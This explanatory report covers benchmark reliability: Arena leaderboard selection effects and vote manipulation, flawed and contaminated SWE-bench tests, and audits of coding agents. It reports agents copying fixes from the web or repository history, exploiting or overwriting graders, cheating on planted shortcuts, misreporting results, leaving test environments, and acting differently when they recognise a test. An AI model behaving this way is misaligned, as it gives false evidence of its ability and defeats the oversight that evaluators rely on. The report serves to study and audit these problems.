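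Models near the top of the leaderboard have similar ratings. In March 2026, Hays, Li and colleagues noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. By the formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. Chance alone can move a rating by 3 points, because a rating based on *n* votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

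The ratings also reflect who votes and what they ask. Singh and colleagues say the users lean towards software developers, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about 2 million votes and leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in comparisons less often than commercial rivals did.

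LMArena let developers test unreleased models under code names. The public datasets leave these tests out, so for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Meta released its Llama 4 models shortly afterwards. The paper's conference abstract does not name Meta but says that the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

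A model's answers about who developed it are imperfect evidence of its origin. One variant's answers named Meta 73 times, while another's did so only once. LMArena's own experimental systems, which pass questions to other companies' models, gave answers naming OpenAI or Google as their developer. The count of Meta variants could therefore be off by a few, but models under several code names named Meta dozens of times, so there is little doubt that Meta tested many variants.

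Some companies' models also appeared much more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Luck inflates these figures somewhat because they are maximums from daily samples of 100 to about 200 comparisons, but it can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena's *two year celebration* attributes this to users wanting frequent access to the best and newest models. Showing those models more often makes the site more pleasant to use, but it also gives the leading companies more data.

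Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with publicly downloadable weights but licences that are not fully open, and 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models. LMArena objected that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. The two sides hardly disagree on the facts, since the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

Past prompts are useful because users repeat them. Of the prompts sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to ask LMArena for a 20% sample.

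To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the leaderboard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
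|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's figure of "up to 112%" comes from this experiment. It is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, so it measures the benefit of training on Arena data, not of publishing the best of several private scores. It also isn't an increase in the Arena rating. LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes, but that correlation comes from models in general and may be weaker for models trained on this kind of prompt.

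The researchers read the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't generalise. MMLU is a weak check of that, because a model could become much better at open-ended conversation without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that training on the test task raises scores on this leaderboard, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would be useful elsewhere.

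The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by spring 2025, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts changes over time, so a retired model keeps a rating based on an older mix. Russian prompts, for instance, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows only that such reversals are possible. Retirement was somewhat more common among open models (88% to 89%) than among commercial ones (80%), a much smaller gap than the one in sampling.

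### What publishing the best of several scores is worth

Suppose that a developer privately tests N equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. If the errors are independent and normal with standard error σ, the published score exceeds the true rating on average by e_N · σ, where e_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

e_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

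In this formula, φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below x. The result grows slowly with N:

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess with 3,000 votes each | Excess with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, luck adds about 13 points, which in March 2026 was enough to move a model up roughly four places near the top of the leaderboard. For 50 variants, Singh and colleagues calculate that luck alone adds 17.7 points, using an approximation that overstates e_N. LMArena's own analysis gives about 11, only a few points lower.

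Correlated errors reduce the amount by which the top variant's score exceeds its true rating. Variants tested in the same weeks face many of the same voters, and if those voters happen to ask about subjects that suit the whole family, all the variants' scores rise together. This shared error doesn't affect which variant scores highest. If the correlation between errors is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the top score among 27 variants exceeds that variant's true rating by 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.

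Luck adds fewer points to the best score when the variants truly differ in quality than when they are all equally good. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an example, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The best of 27 scores will then be about 42 points above the family's average. By the selection formula for normal errors, 400/(400 + 40) of that lead, or about 38 points, reflects real quality, and the other 4 or so are luck.

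Most of the lead would be a real advantage with voters, though Singh and colleagues call all of it a bias. Their headline simulation also counts real differences between variants as bias. One passage reports a rise of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another a rise of about 50 points from testing 20. Those results require scores with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively, far more than the 6 points that come from chance in 3,000 votes. LMArena rightly objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. A developer's gain depends mainly on how different its variants are, which outsiders don't know.

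The researchers also tried the method on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals, about 20 points either way, overlapped. But if these are 95% intervals, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, which is enough to change their ranks on such a crowded leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance alone.

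New votes gradually remove the part of a model's score that comes from luck. If a model enters the leaderboard with 3,000 private votes and a lucky excess of 13 points, another 3,000 votes will halve the excess, provided the operator pools all the votes. After 27,000 new votes, about 1 point will be left. Luck therefore distorts scores most for newly launched models, which also get the most publicity.

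Collecting more votes can't correct for a developer fitting its model to voters' tastes, because the extra votes only measure those tastes more accurately. Private tests help developers do this fitting. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a developer testing an unreleased model could receive the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a model's appeal to voters can differ between versions. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model on LMArena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that it came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta released to the public wrote in a noticeably plainer style, though many people had assumed the two were the same.

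LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could judge. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked 32nd, below several models that had been available for months, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

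Luck among 27 equally good variants would account for a gain of only a few places, not 30, so most of the difference must come from the customisation. This is a plausible case of causal Goodhart, in which a friendlier style wins votes without making the answers more useful. But the votes were real, and some users may have had good reason to prefer the experimental version. Even so, people could learn little from its rank about the model they could download.

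Readers who saw only the rank were misled, but it is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies to prevent similar confusion. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. Meta said that it experimented with many versions.

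### The operator's reply and the rules since then

LMArena rejected the charge that it had an "unstated policy" favouring large companies. The leaderboard's first operator, LMSYS (2024), had published rules on 1 March 2024 that covered both released and unreleased models. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants before release. LMSYS had therefore disclosed that unreleased models could be tested, but apparently had not spelled out that a developer could test many at once.

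The two sides also disagree about whether access was equal. LMArena maintains that any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena's systems could handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts may be accurate, since private testing can be open to everyone and still favour developers who know about it and can afford to train many variants.

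The study recommended five changes:

- publish the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it
- set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time
- retire commercial and open models in equal proportion
- choose pairs of models so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking
- list every model that no longer takes part

LMArena accepted the last of these in part, promising to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 new votes.

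Arena's current rules are stricter about which model a score refers to, and they address the problem in the Maverick case directly. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a score published before the model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. Arena removes the model if the versions differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks.

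Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw a model at any time, so selective reporting can continue. It marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena defended private testing by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In the introduction to its platform, LMArena said it doesn't publish every result because only models that people can use should have a rank, so that others can check the score.

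That is a fair reason to keep unreleased variants out of the ranking, but it doesn't justify hiding how many there were. Singh and colleagues also asked developers to disclose that number. Readers could then use the table above to estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck, and the operator still wouldn't need to rank models the public can't use.

### Submitting near-copies

A developer can get a similar advantage by publicly releasing several nearly identical models. Hays and colleagues studied this case under assumptions that favour the leaderboard: every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, all voters share the same tastes, and nobody tests in private. The only remaining problem is that the number of votes is finite.

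Each copy then gives its developer another chance of coming first. If two companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy and all three scores have independent errors, its chance rises to two-thirds. The copy also gives the other models a new opponent, which can move their ratings up or down, but Hays and colleagues prove that this has only a small effect on any model's chance of winning. Copying therefore helps a developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, and doesn't help one whose model is certain to win or lose.

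In simulations calibrated to Arena's data, some models rose substantially in rank after their developer added one or a few copies of them. Allowing ties would reduce this benefit, because noise could no longer place one model above another that is equally good. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 ranking that accounted for overlapping confidence intervals, but Hays and colleagues report that by March 2026 Arena no longer allowed ties.

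Their proposed defence, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes disagree with that order, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had ranked copy A of Aya-Vision-8B above copy B. If A scores 1,052 and B scores 1,069, both receive 1,052. If the scores are reversed, each copy keeps its own. Either way, Cohere's best result is A's score, just as if it had never submitted B.

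Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s by submitting anything other than one entry per distinct model, where *s* is the number of votes for each pair. Quadrupling the votes therefore halves this limit. The method also makes the ranking more accurate when developers know which of their models is better, and in simulations it did so even when they made some mistakes. A developer that deliberately ranked a weak model above a strong one would risk lowering the strong one's ranking.

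The defence relies on knowing which models belong to the same developer. A company that submitted copies through a partner could escape it, much as Kaggle entrants with several accounts can get around part of the Ladder's protection. The defence also doesn't apply to variants that a developer tests privately and never publishes.

### Manipulating votes, prompts and entries

The methods described so far don't interfere with the voting. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied what a dishonest developer could achieve by also manipulating the comparisons. They took a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models, added simulated votes or entries, and recalculated the ranking. For ethical reasons, they didn't test any manipulation on the live site.

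| What the researchers added | Limit | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, each chosen by recalculating the ratings | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes, chosen by a simple rule | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit the model | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of other models | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies of other models, then favourable prompts | Both limits | 45 places |

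The limit of 10,000 votes is about a tenth of the dataset. Raising a model two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. With the most effective kind of dishonest voting, 23 of the 55 models could rise by more than 10 places. The 45-place rise is exceptional because only nine models moved more than 10 places under the combined method.

A model's rating depends on the strength of its opponents, so votes on other models can affect it. Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that the Bradley-Terry method implicitly follows. Under that rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. Suppose three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B, so B wins by 3 points to 2. Then a third candidate, C, enters. B's supporters rank C last, and A's supporters rank C between A and B. A now wins with 7 points to B's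 6 and C's 2, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

Something similar may happen on real leaderboards without any cheating. When the researchers left out one family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, other models moved up or down by as many as four places. Removing the same number of votes at random could explain only part of these shifts.

The simulated rises probably overstate the danger to the largest leaderboards. The number of manipulated votes needed grew roughly in line with the size of the dataset, and Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, 2% of which is about 100,000. Specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the dataset and are much easier to manipulate. The main results on dishonest voting also assume that the attacker can tell which anonymous models are answering. The researchers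 found this feasible, though less reliable for commercial models than for open ones. They offer no evidence that any developer has manipulated votes in these ways.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering dishonest voting by verifying voters' identities, looking for people whose votes always help the same model, and stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. Someone who manipulates only some of their votes, or spreads their votes across many accounts, would still be hard to catch.

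The operator could counter extra entries by refusing many similar models at once. The researchers also tested a version of the Bradley-Terry method that gives less weight to wins by models that do poorly overall. It cut the largest rise from 15 places to 8, but slightly increased the average possible rise, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It therefore prevents the most extreme cases but leaves small gains available to almost everyone.

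Favourable prompts are the hardest to police, since each vote may be honest. The proposed remedy is to group prompts, for example by language, and give each group a fixed weight, so that many prompts in one language can't dominate the total. Someone would then have to decide how much Hungarian should count compared with English or mathematics. At present, that balance depends on what Arena's users happen to ask, and the growth in Russian prompts shows that it can shift considerably even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

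## Audits of coding and agent benchmarks

Coding benchmarks use a program to run the model's code and check the results, so scores don't depend on which answers people prefer. But the tests can be wrong, and today's AI agents have tools that let them search for the answers or interfere with the grading. In 2026, auditors found all three problems in widely used benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

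SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. The model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the issue was fixed, and has to write a fix. The grader runs two sets of hidden tests on the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The fix has to pass every test in both sets.

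The tests come from the pull request (PR), the package of changes in which a human developer fixed the issue. Developers write these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to remove flawed problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark became a standard part of model launches. Epoch AI later reviewed it and estimated that 5% to 10% of its problems were still flawed.

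By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

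| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails immediately. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, and its tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

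The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them, and a test that rejects good answers is one reason a model might struggle. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. The selection probably also missed problems whose tests accept wrong answers, since those would look easy.

OpenAI's audit found tests that fail correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, misreport the audit as finding tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

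### Fixes that models had already seen

The second fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified is that the projects and their fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data and make models look better than they are. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new setting, edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

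OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the original fix for each problem and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of it. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact code change when given a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of both the description and the fix when given only the task's identifier.

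This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how many points that exposure added, because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. This kind of questioning also has no known false alarm rate, unlike a statistical test for exposure.

Overly strict tests make memory more valuable, because a remembered fix uses exactly the names and behaviour that the tests expect. The two faults therefore don't simply cancel out. For example, if model A has seen no answers and solves 90% of the 418 problems in which OpenAI found no flaw and none of the 82 flawed ones, it scores 75.2%. If model B is weaker and solves 85% of the 418, but remembers enough to pass 31 of the flawed problems, it scores 77.3%.

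On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had some commercial interest in retiring the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and its own model was among those it found to be contaminated. There is a strong case for ignoring small differences among scores near 80%, though a gap between 40% and 80% would still be informative. Epoch AI continues to run the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed".

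### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, had built it with longer tasks. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

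Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

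In one broken task, the model must format entries in a table of contents. The example in the description has one leading space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

This audit also found tests that were too weak, so that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. To see how the two kinds of grading error combine, let *q* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *r* the share of good answers that the grader rejects and *a* the share of bad answers that it accepts. Then

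score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − r − a)

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions (*r*) and accepts 10% of incorrect ones (*a*). A model that solves 80% of the tasks then scores 66%, and one that solves 70% scores 59%. The 10-point difference shrinks to 7 points, but the order stays the same. This holds only if *r* and *a* are the same for every model. If one model can remember or look up the expected answer, the grader will reject fewer of its answers and the order may change.

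The top score suggests that something of this kind was happening. The top-scoring model passed about 587 tasks (80.3%). The engineers counted 482 tasks that were not broken and 69 whose main fault was that their tests were too weak. Even if the model passed all of those, it must have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or found the original fix.

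### Agents that look up the answer

A coding agent can look up an existing fix during a test instead of remembering one. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports how often this happened in an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, it found that Opus had located the finished fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, Opus had found the fix in the project's stored history, which came with the test files. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

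Cursor then reran the test with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, but this share overstates how much retrieval raised its score. Those attempts account for about 55 points of the original score, and removing access lowered the score by 14 points. If removing access affected only those attempts, the model still solved about three-quarters of these tasks by itself.

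The same change reordered the models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers more programming languages. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting, including these four:

| Model and setting | Ordinary score | Restricted score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st to 1st |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10th to 11th |
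| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

Among the Claude models at the highest setting, the loss grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. It did not grow like this among the GPT models. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do this far more often, which fits the Claude results better than the GPT ones.

Scores fell when Cursor blocked the shortcut, which is some of the clearest evidence that the shortcut had inflated them. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because Cursor reported the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro for its own model. The size of the effect is less certain. The restrictions may also have blocked useful documentation, and agents searched for fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working. Cursor's copies of the test files also predated a change that SWE-bench's maintainers made to remove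 later project history.

The share of a model's passes that were copied is a poor measure of how much copying raises its score. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), an earlier review by Datacurve, a supplier of coding data, found that about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes on SWE-bench Pro had copied the stored fix, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than a point when Cursor removed the history. The model may have copied fixes mainly for tasks it could solve anyway, or Datacurve's prompts may have encouraged more copying.

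The effect is large enough to matter to buyers. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the leading models score between 49% and 79% and that single-digit gains influence product decisions. Evaluators can prevent much of the problem. When Epoch AI runs the older benchmark, it gives agents no network access and deletes all project history after the date of the issue (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

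Looking up a known fix isn't always wrong. A programmer who found that someone had already fixed a bug would be foolish not to use the fix, and Jain accepts that some tests should let agents use the web and the project's history. But readers are mistaken if they take the score on such a test as a measure of how well a model can fix a bug that nobody has solved yet.

### Graders within the agent's reach

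A benchmark that blocks web access is still vulnerable if the agent can influence the grader. Agents often work in the same computing environment that later runs the tests. If the grader relies on files or results that the agent could have changed, the agent may be able to get full marks for work it has not done.

Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley showed in April 2026 that a program could score 100% on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The program scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a desktop computer.

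A month later, Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, described an automated auditor and applied it to ten benchmarks. The auditor had to run each benchmark through its official entry point and could use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks and found 219 separate flaws. Some flaws involved a shared environment, while others left reference answers where the agent could find them or let the agent influence an AI model acting as the grader.

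An audit of this kind shows that an agent could score highly without any ability, but not that any published score was obtained that way, and an ordinary agent may never try the exploit. Some agents do cheat during real tests, however. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project history, and without them its score would be about 61%. They also cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI agents being tested in July 2026 went outside their test environment to look for a benchmark's stored solutions.

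Many of the flaws can be repaired. Wang and colleagues alternated between attacking a benchmark and fixing the flaws that the attack had exploited. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. On OSWorld and on WebArena, which tests the use of websites, the auditor found no more exploits after at most three rounds of repairs. However, the same auditor both found the flaws and checked the repairs, so a different attacker might still succeed.

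Flaws in a benchmark can make scores too low as well as too high. Before the Berkeley audits, ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reported that OSWorld understated agents' performance by 28 points because some of its checks relied on outdated versions of websites. ddkang also found that an agent could pass every test in SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, by overwriting the tests.

### How often agents take a shortcut

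*BAITBENCH* measures how often agents cheat when they have a choice, using shortcuts planted in the data instead of in the grader. In each of its three kinds of machine-learning task, the agent writes a program that predicts a target value from the 50 numerical features in each row of data. The agent can check its program against a public test set as often as it likes. *BAITBENCH* then scores the final program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work.

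In the first task, the rows belong to entities, such as users or devices. The target follows this formula:

target = learnable signal + entity's own offset + noise

In the first task, an agent can't predict each entity's offset from the features. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so it can estimate the offset by averaging an entity's known targets. This method doesn't work on the hidden test, which contains only new entities. The second task hides near-copies of the public test rows in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that it can't do better than 50%.

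The researchers ran seven agents 180 times each and used two AI models to judge whether the final program cheated. On average, the judges found cheating in 57.1% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%. Agents cheated in 82.5% of runs on the entity task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task.

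In half of the runs, the prompt warned agents against shortcuts, including using overlapping entities and duplicates. The average rate was 60.2% without this warning and 54.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%.

The rate without the warning is open to dispute as evidence of cheating. The prompt asked only for the best public score, and a business that will keep serving the same users has good reason to predict their behaviour from their past results. The 54.0% rate with the warning is better evidence, because that prompt ruled the method out. The agents also usually seemed to know what they were doing, since six of the seven recognised the shortcut or questioned their method in the large majority of runs that both judges classed as cheating.

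None of these agents is among the newest models. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, published results for 20 models, including several from November. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

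| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others are from InternetUA. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. The newest models from these two companies seem to cheat less, at least in tests like these. But a recent release doesn't guarantee a low rate, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra and cheated far more often.

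The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios, so Gray Swan's 0.8% and BaitBench's 57.1% don't form a trend. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but on a different set of traps, peralice found rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first Fable seemed almost perfectly honest, and the author suspected that the grader's flags were false alarms. A closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code, so a grader that relied on the agent's account would have missed the cheating. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less on one task after being told it was in a benchmark, so part of its low rate may come from recognising tests.

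### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even if no agent cheated and every test were sound, a benchmark score could overstate how useful the code is. To investigate this, METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each fix (accept it into the project), without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

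Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the merge rate and the automated grader's score from about 35 points to about 24 (standard error 2.7). Even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

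Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they ignored the project's conventions. METR points out that better prompts might solve many of these problems, and that the models had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review.

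The gap METR found looks more like narrow coverage than gaming. The tests weren't designed to measure readability, so a model can fall short on it without anyone having optimised for the benchmark. If developers were raising scores at the expense of everything else, the gap should grow over time. It grew by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the top score when they were released, it grew by only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects it appeared to shrink. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automated grader doesn't reward.

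Maintainer review doesn't protect against contamination, however. A model that has memorised the original fix will submit code that a maintainer once accepted, so memorisation could narrow this gap.

METR also checked whether the grader rejected valid fixes, the fault OpenAI had found, by showing maintainers some fixes that the grader had failed. The grader had rejected a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues. This result is hard to compare with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI looked only at problems that had defeated a strong model and counted those whose tests could reject a good fix, even if they had not done so. METR's maintainers could also turn down a working fix for its style, which could lower METR's count. With only 27 issues, the true rate by METR's measure could be as high as about 19%.

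### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

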